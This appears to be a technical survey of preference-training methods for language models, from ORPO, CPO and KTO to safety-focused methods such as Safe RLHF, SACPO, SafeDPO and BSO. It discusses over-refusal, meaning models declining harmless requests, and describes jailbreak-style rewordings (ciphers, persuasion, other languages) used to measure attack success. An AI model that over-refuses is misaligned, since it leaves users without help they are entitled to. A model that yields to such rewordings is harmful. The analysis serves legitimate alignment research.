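Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a small penalty for rejected answers to SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) argued that this makes a separate preference stage unnecessary. They had found that training a small base model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF made the rejected answers more probable too. SFT had taught the model the general style of a conversation, but its loss does not penalise bad replies.

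Let P(y) be the average probability per token that the model gives to an answer y (the geometric mean). The odds of the answer are P(y)/(1 − P(y)), and the loss for one pair is:

−ln P(chosen) − λ × ln σ( ln[odds(chosen)/odds(rejected)] )

The first term is the SFT loss. The second is the penalty, which shrinks as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. Neither term uses a reference model. Lambda (λ) sets the strength of the penalty, and Hong and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models.

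Suppose P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, and λ is 0.1. The SFT term pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up with a weight of 1. The penalty adds 0.08 to that and pushes the rejected answer's log-probability down with a weight of 0.067. Anything the two answers share, such as ending properly, still gets a net upward push of about 1.01, whereas in DPO the two pushes would cancel. This net upward push is a good reason to expect ORPO to work on a base model.

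Hong and colleagues used a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities because they wanted a milder penalty on rejected answers. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5, the odds ratio reaches 9 when the rejected answer's probability falls to 0.1, while the probability ratio doesn't reach 9 until it falls to 0.056. They argue that the stronger penalty can make the output degenerate when the model is still learning to hold a conversation.

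They trained three base models on UltraFeedback alone. These are win rates without a correction for length:

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained by Meta with RLHF | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr-Beta (Mistral-7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback | 91.4% | 12.2% |

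The DPO models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves were weak baselines. After SFT and DPO, Phi-2 won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and the equivalent Llama-2 model produced text that they could not evaluate. Zephyr-Beta is a fairer comparison. ORPO leads it by about one point on each AlpacaEval benchmark, within the margin of error, and their MT-Bench scores are almost the same (7.32 for ORPO and 7.34 for Zephyr).

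Hong and colleagues also compared ORPO with SFT followed by DPO on small OPT models, using a reward model as the judge. On HH-RLHF, ORPO won 42% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion.

### CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, designed CPO for machine translation. Its loss is:

−ln σ( β × ln p(chosen) − β × ln p(rejected) ) − ln p(chosen)

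The first term is the DPO loss without the reference model. The reference model's two terms would cancel if it gave every answer the same probability. Xu and colleagues justify the change with a theorem about an ideal reference model that already matches the distribution of the chosen answers. With that reference, the DPO loss is at most the simplified loss plus a constant, so training on the simplified loss lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary DPO, which uses the starting model as its reference.

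The second term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. As in DPO, the gradients from the first term cancel on anything the two answers share, but the SFT term still applies there in full. CPO should therefore work on a base model for the same reason as ORPO. *RainbowPO* (2024) also groups the two methods, since both add an SFT term and drop the reference model. ORPO differs mainly in using odds and averaging over the length of the answer.

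The original paper made no claim about base models. Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a version of Llama-2 that had already been through fine-tuning on text in several languages and then on human translations. They trained it on about 22,000 pairs, updating only 0.1% as many weights as the model contains. For translations out of English, the average score from one automatic quality measure was:

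| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.7 |
| After more SFT, on the chosen translations | 82.4 |
| After DPO | 82.1 |
| After CPO | 85.7 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 83.8 |

Removing either term from the CPO loss made the translations worse. Adding the SFT term to ordinary DPO significantly improved them, so the term helped with or without a reference model, even in a model that had already had plenty of supervised training. The evidence on raw base models comes from Saeidi and colleagues, who found that Mistral did about as well on MT-Bench after CPO or KTO as after SFT.

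### KTO

KTO is short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is a prompt, one answer and a label, which is cheaper to collect than a comparison. Let r be the answer's log-ratio, ln(p/q). The loss is:

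- for a good answer, λ(good) × [1 − σ( β × (r − z) )]
- for a bad answer, λ(bad) × [1 − σ( β × (z − r) )]

The reference point z is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model. A good answer's log-ratio has to exceed z before it counts as an improvement, so the model can't make progress just by changing its outputs indiscriminately. Measuring z exactly would require sampling from the model, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios and replacing any negative result with zero.

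KTO has no SFT term and keeps the reference model, so the explanation for ORPO and CPO doesn't apply to it. At the start of training, r and z are both zero, so with equal λ values the loss raises the log-probability of good answers and lowers that of bad answers with equal weight. If the data are ordinary preference pairs split into separate good and bad examples, the first KTO update has the same direction as the first DPO update.

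DPO and KTO behave differently later in training. Suppose both answers have lost probability, with log-ratios of −20 for the good one and −25 for the bad one. DPO still pushes both answers equally hard. With a beta of 0.1 and z at zero, KTO pushes the good answer up about 1.5 times as hard as it pushes the bad one down, because the bad answer is already further below the reference point. This works against likelihood displacement, and it may help keep a base model from drifting into text that nobody has rated.

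As a possible explanation, Ethayarajh and colleagues note that when they skipped SFT, models trained with DPO rambled and made up entire conversations, while KTO kept the average answer length roughly the same.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* claims that KTO needs no SFT if the pre-trained model is good enough. In experiments with the first LLaMA models, KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO at 13 and 30 billion parameters, and no other method tested was competitive without SFT. KTO alone was also significantly better than DPO alone at 7 and 30 billion parameters. With the weaker Pythia models, KTO and DPO did not differ significantly.

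They later repeated the test on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO from the base model | 11.3% | 65.3 | 57.9 |
| SFT, then KTO | 10.6% | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| KTO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 18.9% | 64.3 | 76.4 |

Skipping SFT before KTO made little difference, apart from a loss of about two points in maths. These results support the claim that KTO works without SFT, but they don't include a DPO run from the same base model. The best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best rate for DPO, so a comparison at a single learning rate can favour either method.

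### Giving ORPO a separate SFT stage

A method that works from a base model might work better after SFT. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tested this for ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B. They used UltraFeedback for both SFT and preference training, so that the two-stage models didn't see any extra data. They tuned the settings for each version and let the one-stage runs last up to two epochs to match the two-stage budget.

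| Training | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO from the base model | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO's penalty alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

ORPO applied to the base model scored more than twice as high as SFT, which supports the original claim that it can learn from preferences without a separate supervised stage. But it scored about nine points below the best two-stage runs. After SFT, the ORPO penalty and DPO performed about equally well, each slightly ahead on one of the two benchmarks.

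Adding a separate SFT stage did not help while the SFT term remained in the loss. That term probably dominates the training. In the worked example above, it pushed on the chosen answer more than ten times as strongly as the penalty did, and it keeps pulling the model towards the dataset's answers after the model has learned the format. Consistent with this, the one-stage methods did best with a λ of 1, the highest value Gorbatovski and colleagues tried and several times the values in the original paper.

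They also give an algebraic reason for removing the SFT term, which is that the penalty already contains it. Written out in full, the penalty is:

−ln P(chosen) − ln(1 − P(rejected)) + ln[ P(chosen)(1 − P(rejected)) + P(rejected)(1 − P(chosen)) ]

The first part is the SFT loss, but the last part can offset it. If the two answers have the same probability, the whole expression equals ln 2, however high or low that probability is. The penalty alone therefore doesn't raise the probability of what both answers share, so a base model would still need SFT to learn it.

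### How much SFT is enough

Gorbatovski and colleagues then varied the amount of SFT by training the Llama base model on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations). They applied eight preference methods to each resulting model and to the original base model.

With about 10% of the data, or roughly 21,000 conversations, every method achieved at least 95% of the length-controlled win rate it reached with all the data. With less than 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than most other methods. Both use a reference model, which may stabilise training when the starting model is weak.

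This is about twenty times the 1,000 demonstrations that helped in Raghavendra and colleagues' maths experiment, which taught only one fixed layout. In both cases, the first demonstrations helped far more than later ones.

The experiment probably exaggerates how badly the methods do on the raw base model, because Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the settings for models with full SFT and reused them for every other starting point. In their earlier test, the best learning rate for ORPO was twenty times higher when training started from the base model than when it started from the SFT model, although the base-model runs also included the SFT term in the loss.

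### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The same study found that, after SFT, the eight methods differed mainly in how they use each pair of answers. Pairwise losses depend on the gap between the two answers' scores, while pointwise losses push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately.

| Pairwise method | Arena-Hard | Pointwise method | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
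| DPO | 19.0% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| ORPO (penalty alone) | 20.9% | ASFT | 13.5% |

These results are for Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-7B showed the same split between the two groups, but the groups were much closer with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. There was no consistent difference between methods that scored answers by odds and those that compared them with a reference model.

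Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity by continuing to adjust the scores of pairs it already ranks correctly, which leaves less for the harder pairs. The difference between the two kinds of loss appears on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and neither loss performs well on very hard ones.

KTO and CPO were not among the eight methods. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback, KTO reached 53.5% on GSM8K and DPO 40.0%. KTO also scores answers separately, so one might have expected it to do worse than DPO after SFT. The conflict remains unresolved because GSM8K tests maths rather than chat, and the DPO run may not have had the best settings.

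### Training a base model on its own answers

All of these experiments used fixed sets of answers collected before training. In iterative (or online) DPO, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, and a program or reward model scores them. The best and worst answers become a preference pair. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the updated model writes new answers and the process repeats.

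This could help a base model in two ways. First, the pairs are on-policy, which should reduce squeezing. Second, they can teach format, because some of a base model's attempts put the final answer where the prompt asked for it, while others ramble without giving one. If an automatic checker can't find the answer, it marks the attempt as wrong, so format becomes one of the differences between the chosen and rejected answers.

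Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tried this in February 2025 in a project called Online-DPO-R1. They started from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used a rule-based checker in place of a reward model, and took their prompts from two collections of maths problems. The project's page on RLHFlow, a public collection of training code, gives the average accuracy on five maths benchmarks:

| Training given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy |
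|---|---|
| None | 33.9% |
| SFT only | 44.4% |
| Repeated SFT on its own correct answers (RAFT) | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 47.0% |
| Iterative DPO with an added SFT term | 46.2% |
| SFT, then iterative DPO | 51.8% |
| PPO | 51.8% |

Ordinary DPO, with no supervised stage and no SFT term in the loss, raised the base model's accuracy by 13 points. Adding an SFT term did not help, but a separate SFT stage added almost five points. The result for the SFT term differs from that of *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which included one in its version of iterative DPO and reported large improvements on GSM8K and other reasoning benchmarks.

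PPO's lead over DPO from the base model is uncertain because much of it comes from AIME 2024, one of the five benchmarks, which has only 30 problems. PPO solved 13 of them and DPO solved 8. Without that benchmark, PPO's lead shrinks from 4.8 points to 1.9, and SFT followed by DPO scores higher than PPO.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues made a more careful comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (April 2025). They trained the same base model with the same DPO code, tuned each method separately and averaged results over 16 answers to each problem. They left out AIME 2024 because its results were too noisy.

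| Training given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math500 | Minerva Math | Olympiad Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0% | 31.2% | 39.3% | 48.8% |
| RAFT | 77.4% | 40.8% | 38.6% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 79.0% | 39.3% | 39.1% | 52.5% |
| GRPO | 81.3% | 45.5% | 42.2% | 56.3% |

DPO more than doubled the base model's accuracy but came last among the trained models. It fell behind mainly on Minerva Math, and did as well as PPO on Olympiad Bench. RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, beat DPO here but lost to it in the earlier project, so it is unclear from the two studies which of these simple methods is better.

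Like reinforcement learning, the approach works only if some of the base model's attempts succeed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B suited the method because it specialises in mathematics and could already solve 65% of the Math500 problems in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A general chat model also needs a different scorer, since a program can't check most conversations. *Reasoning-Guided Exploration for Online DPO* extends the method to general tasks by combining a reward model with a rubric that the model being trained uses to grade its own reasoning.

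### Whether the loss, the SFT term or the data is the obstacle

Base models probably struggle to learn from DPO when it is used with off-policy pairs. These pairs contain text that a base model would rarely write, and they contrast two answers that already share the format the model has yet to learn. The DPO loss alone doesn't prevent learning, since it produced large gains in mathematics when the model trained on its own answers. An SFT term isn't essential either, since iterative DPO and KTO both worked without one. SFT does teach the missing format, and ORPO's results suggest that it does so better as a short first stage than as a permanent part of the loss.

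The evidence that the data caused Zephyr's DPO-only model to fail is indirect. The successful DPO runs differed from the Zephyr ablation in who wrote the answers, but also in the base model, the task and the number of training rounds. Zephyr's DPO-only model also failed at conversation, which maths benchmarks don't test. A direct test would train two copies of one base model with DPO on the same chat prompts, one using the model's own scored answers and the other using answers from other models, and compare their results on MT-Bench.

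SFT can still help when the answers are fresh, even if the data is the main obstacle. It improved iterative DPO in the Online-DPO-R1 experiments, and 21,000 conversations are a small requirement for a developer who already has them.

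## Experiments on training for safety and helpfulness together

Most of the experiments so far trained models to give better answers in general. Developers usually want a chat model both to answer ordinary requests usefully and to refuse dangerous ones. Preference data can contradict itself on this, because the chosen answer to a prompt may either help or decline.

### One prompt and three answers

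Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put in its food to make it sleep?" A model could respond in at least three ways:

- a full answer, which names a sedative and explains how to hide it in meat
- a flat refusal, which says only "I can't help with that"
- a safe alternative, which warns that drugging the dog could kill it and suggests talking to the neighbour or keeping a noise diary for the council.

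An annotator judging only helpfulness would probably rank the full answer first and the flat refusal last, while one judging only harmlessness would rank the full answer last. If a dataset contains only these two responses, the annotator's criterion determines which is labelled as preferred, and therefore whether DPO trains the model towards answering or refusing.

When annotators give a single overall ranking, the resulting preference pairs label responses only as "chosen" or "rejected" and don't record whether safety or helpfulness decided the preference. Suppose an annotator ranks the safe alternative first, the flat refusal second and the full answer third. The safe alternative beats the full answer because it is safer, but it beats the flat refusal because it is more useful. Another annotator could reasonably swap second and third place.

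In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) measured how much it confuses people to judge helpfulness and safety in a single ranking. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they ranked answers separately for each quality, but 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall ranking. Researchers who checked a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate rankings but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

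### Trade-offs, over-refusal and poor data

When safety training makes a model less helpful, there are several possible reasons:

- The request may be harmful in itself, as with the neighbour's dog. This is a real trade-off, since no answer can explain how to drug the dog and also be safe.
- The model may over-refuse, which means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An example would be refusing to say how to calm your own dog during fireworks. The user loses a useful answer and nobody is safer.
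- The data may be poor. If many labels are wrong, or both answers in a pair are equally harmful, better data could improve safety and helpfulness together.

A falling helpfulness score doesn't show whether a model is over-refusing. To detect over-refusal, researchers need to test the model on harmless prompts that look dangerous, and few of the studies below did.

### The constrained objective

Many researchers treat safety as a limit that the model must respect while it becomes as helpful as possible. Let cost(y) be a number that is positive when the answer y is harmful and zero or negative when it is safe. The rest of the notation is the same as for RLHF, with p for the model in training and q for the reference model. The goal is to find the p that maximises:

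average reward − β × KL(p, q), subject to cost(y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model can give

The reward measures only helpfulness. Enforcing a cost limit on every possible answer is hard, so most methods limit the average cost, which is a weaker constraint. For example, if nine answers have a cost of −2 and a tenth has a cost of +10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is harmful.

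A standard way to handle an average limit is to turn it into a penalty:

average of (reward − λ × cost) − β × KL(p, q)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets how heavily harm counts against an answer. Each cell in the next table is the reward minus λ times the cost for one of the three answers about the dog. The rewards (2, 1 and −1) and costs (3, −1 and −2) are invented.

| λ | Full answer | Safe alternative | Flat refusal |
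|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | −13 | 6 | 9 |

With no penalty, the full answer scores best, and with a moderate penalty, the safe alternative does. When λ is 5, the flat refusal scores best, because its slightly lower harm now outweighs its much lower reward. Too high a penalty on harm can therefore cause over-refusal even when the labels are correct.

### Mixed data, fixed weights and Safe RLHF

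The simplest design is to put both kinds of preference into one dataset and train on it as usual. The balance between them depends on the labels and on the number of pairs of each kind. Dai and colleagues tried this with PPO, using a single overall ranking. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with separate rankings. Thakkar and colleagues also found that mixing the two preferences weakened DPO.

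Another option is to train separate models for reward and cost, then combine their scores using a fixed weight, λ. Dai and colleagues tested seven values between 0.01 and 100. Values of 5 or more, and of 0.5 or less, improved either safety or helpfulness but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as their own method, Safe RLHF, which adjusts λ during training.

Safe RLHF works as follows:

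1. Crowdworkers label each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. The developers train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, which teach it to give harmful answers a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero.
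3. PPO trains the language model on the combined score. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and when the model meets the limit λ falls again.

The third step is meant to prevent the outcome in the last row of the table, since λ stays high only while the model is producing too much harm. This step needs a cost model with a meaningful zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks because it learns only from comparisons.

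### SACPO: one aim after the other

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, replaced this pipeline with two rounds of direct preference training. Their method, SACPO, uses the fact that the best model for the penalised objective is proportional to:

q(y) × exp(reward/β) × exp(−λ × cost/β)

The first two factors describe the best model for helpfulness alone. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the result as the reference model for a second round on safety pairs, with β/λ in place of β. For example, if β is 0.1 and λ is 4, the second round uses 0.025. A larger λ penalises harm more heavily and lowers this value, which lets the model move further from what it learned in the first round.

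In theory, the order of the rounds makes no difference if each round reaches its optimum, which real DPO training may not do. Wachi and colleagues got similar results from both orders at most settings, but saw a clear gap when they trained for safety first and used a β/λ of 0.01. In the safety round, the DPO loss worked well but the KTO loss did significantly worse, and the researchers don't settle why.

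Finding the right λ by repeated training takes a lot of compute, so Wachi and colleagues trained one model with a deliberately high λ and averaged its weights with those of the helpfulness-only model. Changing the proportions in the average shifted the balance between helpfulness and safety without further training. This worked better than averaging two models trained separately, one on helpfulness and one on safety.

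SACPO also gives a theoretical reason to start from an already-aligned model. Such a model can replace the result of the first round, leaving only the safety round to run. The main experiments did not test this because they started from an SFT model.

In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) combined both aims in the same training data and adjusted λ between DPO runs. They report higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same safety limit. Their method still needs reward and cost models to construct the preference pairs.

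### SafeDPO: relabelled pairs and a safety margin

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the strict version of the constraint, in which every answer must be safe. It gives harmful answers a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal model never produces them and chooses among safe answers according to helpfulness.

No reward or cost model is necessary. SafeDPO starts with pairs labelled for helpfulness, plus a safety label for each answer, and applies three rules:

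- If the chosen answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen answer is harmful and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both answers are harmful, drop the pair.

In the dog example, the helpfulness labels rank the full answer first, the safe alternative second and the flat refusal last. The rules reverse the two pairs that include the full answer and keep the third, so the safe alternative now ranks first, the flat refusal second and the full answer last. Unlike the penalty with a λ of 5, this ranking gives the flat refusal no advantage for being slightly safer than an answer that is already safe.

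SafeDPO then runs ordinary DPO with one change. For pairs with a safe chosen answer and a harmful rejected one, the loss is:

−ln σ( margin − Δ )

The margin is the usual difference in implicit rewards, and Δ is a setting that increases the gap required. With a Δ of 2 and a beta of 0.1, the weight on the pair's first update is σ(2), or 0.88, instead of 0.5, and it does not fall to 0.5 until the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 20. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the ideal model, because that model already gives harmful answers zero probability and so meets the wider gap.

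They also trained a model with DPO after removing every pair whose chosen answer was harmful. They conclude that this filtering is not enough, and that training has to make harmful answers less likely.

The proofs assume that the starting model, which serves as the reference, gives safe answers at least some minimum probability for every prompt. An SFT model that has seen refusals probably meets this condition by a wider margin than a base model, which may rarely write a recognisable refusal.

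Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cat-DPO* that a model trained with a single margin can look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. They give each category its own margin, which adapts during training.

### BSO: matching ratios

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derived a family of losses that includes SafeDPO. Instead of giving harmful answers an infinitely low reward, they subtract a fixed penalty, C. For any two answers, the ideal model's ratio of probabilities is then the product of:

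- the same ratio under the reference model
- the odds that people find the first answer more helpful, raised to the power 1/β
- exp(−C/β) if only the first answer is harmful, or exp(C/β) if only the second is.

Suppose people find the full answer about the dog more helpful than the safe alternative by odds of 3 to 1. The penalty reverses this preference once C exceeds ln 3, or about 1.1. If C is 2 and beta is 0.1, the ideal model shifts the odds towards the safe alternative by a factor of about 8,200.

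A density ratio is the ratio of two probability distributions. BSO (Bregman safety optimisation) measures how far an estimated density ratio is from its target using Bregman divergences, a family of measures that each give a different training loss. The logistic divergence gives exactly the SafeDPO loss, with C as the margin Δ.

The losses differ in how strongly they weight each pair. Let R be exp(C − margin) for a pair with a safe chosen answer and a harmful rejected one. SafeDPO's weight is R/(1 + R), which never exceeds 1, while the weight in the version Nguyen and colleagues prefer keeps growing as R increases. Both weights are 0.5 when R is 1, but when R is 10, SafeDPO's is 0.91 and the other is 4.1.

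Like SafeDPO, BSO swaps or drops pairs with a harmful chosen answer, because a very large C makes training unstable. Nguyen and colleagues found that a C of 30 worked best for their smaller model. With a lower C, the model was helpful but only slightly safer. At 40 and above, it avoided more requests and its safety score fell. Under the printed formula, a C of 30 gives a safe-over-harmful pair an initial weight of about 10¹⁵, so the cap on the size of each update probably had a large effect on these results.

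Training harder on the same pairs has other limits. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training with DPO overfits severely, partly because the model learns unevenly from the two answers in a pair. Its method compensates by adjusting the strength of training on each answer.

### Reported results and starting models

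All four methods used data from the same project, PKU-SafeRLHF, but they did not all start from the same kind of model:

| Method | Starting model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, three rounds | Alpaca-7B | Harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5% | Elo rating up by 364 points |
| SACPO | Alpaca-7B | Better than Safe RLHF | Better than Safe RLHF |
| SafeDPO | Alpaca-7B after further SFT | Close to 100% safe | Competitive with other methods |
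| BSO | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Better than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF | Better than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF |

People judged the Safe RLHF answers. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the starting model. The gains come from added data as well as the algorithm. Each round added new preference data, and from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

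Alpaca-7B is LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, which makes it easy to collect informative pairs. It also has much room for improvement. An already-aligned model would produce fewer such pairs and could gain less.

The BSO results fit this expectation. The method's advantage over its rivals was smaller for the Llama model than for the Qwen model. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to Llama's better starting alignment, but the models also differ in size and family, so the evidence is only suggestive. None of these experiments applied its method to a raw base model.

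### OPT-350M with and without SFT

The small study *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* did include a raw base model. Piyush Pant trained Meta's OPT-350M on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. An existing reward model scored answers to 50 prompts for harmlessness and 50 for helpfulness, and answers above a cut-off counted as harmless or helpful.

| Training given to OPT-350M | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Average |
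|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% | 32% |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

DPO alone more than doubled the share of helpful answers, but SFT alone did better on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding DPO after SFT raised helpfulness further but lowered harmlessness. The table therefore contradicts the abstract, which describes the combination as best on every metric.

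These results are weak evidence about safety. With 50 prompts, the difference between 42% and 36% is three answers. DPO also had less training than SFT.

The scoring is another reason for doubt. Pant chose the cut-offs by hand and used the same reward model for both qualities, so a low "harmlessness" score could mean a poor answer rather than a harmful one. Ranking the models by average reward on the harmful prompts also gives a different order from the table, with the combination of SFT and DPO last: −3.52 after SFT, −3.58 after DPO, −3.60 for the untrained model and −3.68 after both.

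The preference data may have been part of the problem. Pant found many pairs in the harmlessness data whose two answers were about equally harmful. DPO depends on the contrast between the two answers, so such pairs may weaken it more than they weaken SFT.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also reports that SFT and DPO complement each other. It adds a small component to a model and trains it to imitate a safer version of that model. SFT alone kept the text fluent but brought limited safety gains. DPO alone made the answers safer but degraded the writing, and SFT followed by DPO gave answers that were both fluent and safe.

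### Safety training on base and instruct models

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) used larger models and harder tests in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*. They tested safety on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests with 20 kinds of rewording, including slang, persuasion, ciphers and other languages. They reported the attack success rate, which is how often the model gave a harmful answer, so lower is safer. They measured utility by accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

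The ordinary DPO models first went through SFT on a mixture of 16,000 general examples and 4,000 refusals. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the MMLU score.

| Base model | No training | Safety SFT | Safety SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% / 17.8% | 26.0% / 43.8% | 9.1% / 41.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7% / 29.1% | 11.3% / 52.0% | 1.0% / 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.0% / 38.7% | 9.2% / 60.5% | 1.0% / 58.0% |
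| Mistral-7B | 41.4% / 42.2% | 30.2% / 48.3% | 3.8% / 41.5% |

DPO made every model much safer than SFT alone had. It also lowered every model's MMLU score. Mistral's fell the most, from 48.3% to 41.5%, but the 41.5% may be a copying error, because the paper reports the same score and standard deviation for Llama-2 after DPO. The other three models lost between 1.4 and 2.5 points.

The untrained models would look more dangerous if the tests excluded requests written in cipher. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 78% of plain requests but less than 1% of encoded ones, probably because it could not decode them. A low attack success rate can result from a lack of ability as well as from good safety training.

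Hu and colleagues trained each model to write out its reasoning before its answer, so that it would work out why a request is harmful before refusing it. In about 15% of the failures that remained after this training, safe reasoning was followed by a harmful answer, or harmful reasoning by a safe answer. Their method, alignment-weighted DPO, computes separate DPO losses for the reasoning and the answer, and gives more weight to whichever part differs more in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected responses.

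On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an attack success rate of 0.8%, compared with 1.8% for ordinary DPO on the same data. About four-fifths of that improvement came from encoded requests, where the results varied widely.

They also applied the full procedure to the Instruct version of the model:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Base, after the full procedure | 0.8% | 58.3% |
| Instruct, before training | 7.2% | 63.3% |
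| Instruct, after SFT with reasoning | 6.1% | 59.4% |
| Instruct, after the full procedure | 2.9% | 65.3% |

After training, the Instruct model scored seven points higher on MMLU than the model trained from the base, but more attacks succeeded against it. Most of the safety gap came from requests in other languages, which succeeded 9.1% of the time against the Instruct model and 1.4% against the other.

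The drop to 59.4% after SFT needs checking, because the paper reports the same score and standard deviation for a different experiment. If the figure is right, further SFT lowered the finished chat model's score, and preference training then raised it above its original level.

Before extra training, Mistral-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 34.5%, not far below its base model's 41.4%. In terms of safety, it is closer to an ordinary SFT model than to an already-aligned one.

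### How far to trust automatic judges

Nearly all of these scores come from other models used as judges. These judges are reliable enough to detect large changes, such as a fall in harmful answers from half to a few per cent. In the Safe RLHF experiments, people and GPT-4 both rated the final model more helpful and safer than Alpaca-7B. The gain in helpfulness was 364 Elo points in the human ratings and 245 in GPT-4's.

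Small differences between methods are less certain. Nguyen and colleagues compared BSO with other methods using a cost model built by Dai and colleagues, who reported that it correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or harmful. It correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 70.4% of the time. A lead of a few points could come from the cost model's errors, particularly if one method's style of answer is easier to classify. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the Llama comparison with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge, and BSO again came first.

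The judge's scores also depend on how its instructions are worded. When Hu and colleagues paraphrased their instructions to GPT-4o, the new harmfulness scores had a correlation with the original scores of 0.91 for answers alone, 0.67 for reasoning and answer together, and 0.58 for reasoning alone. Their method uses the reasoning scores to weight the training loss, so unreliable judgements affect the training as well as the evaluation.

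A judge can also confuse safety with helpfulness. Wachi and colleagues noticed that, on prompts designed to provoke harm, GPT-4 rated safe models as more helpful than people did. They therefore measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 harmful ones.

Ordinary prompts still don't test the borderline cases where over-refusal is most likely. Hu and colleagues' tests could miss over-refusal altogether, because all the safety prompts are harmful, the judge gives its best score to a clear refusal, and a model can answer multiple-choice questions well while refusing many reasonable requests. WildJailbreak, the source of their preference prompts, includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to discourage over-refusal, but Hu and colleagues used only the harmful requests.

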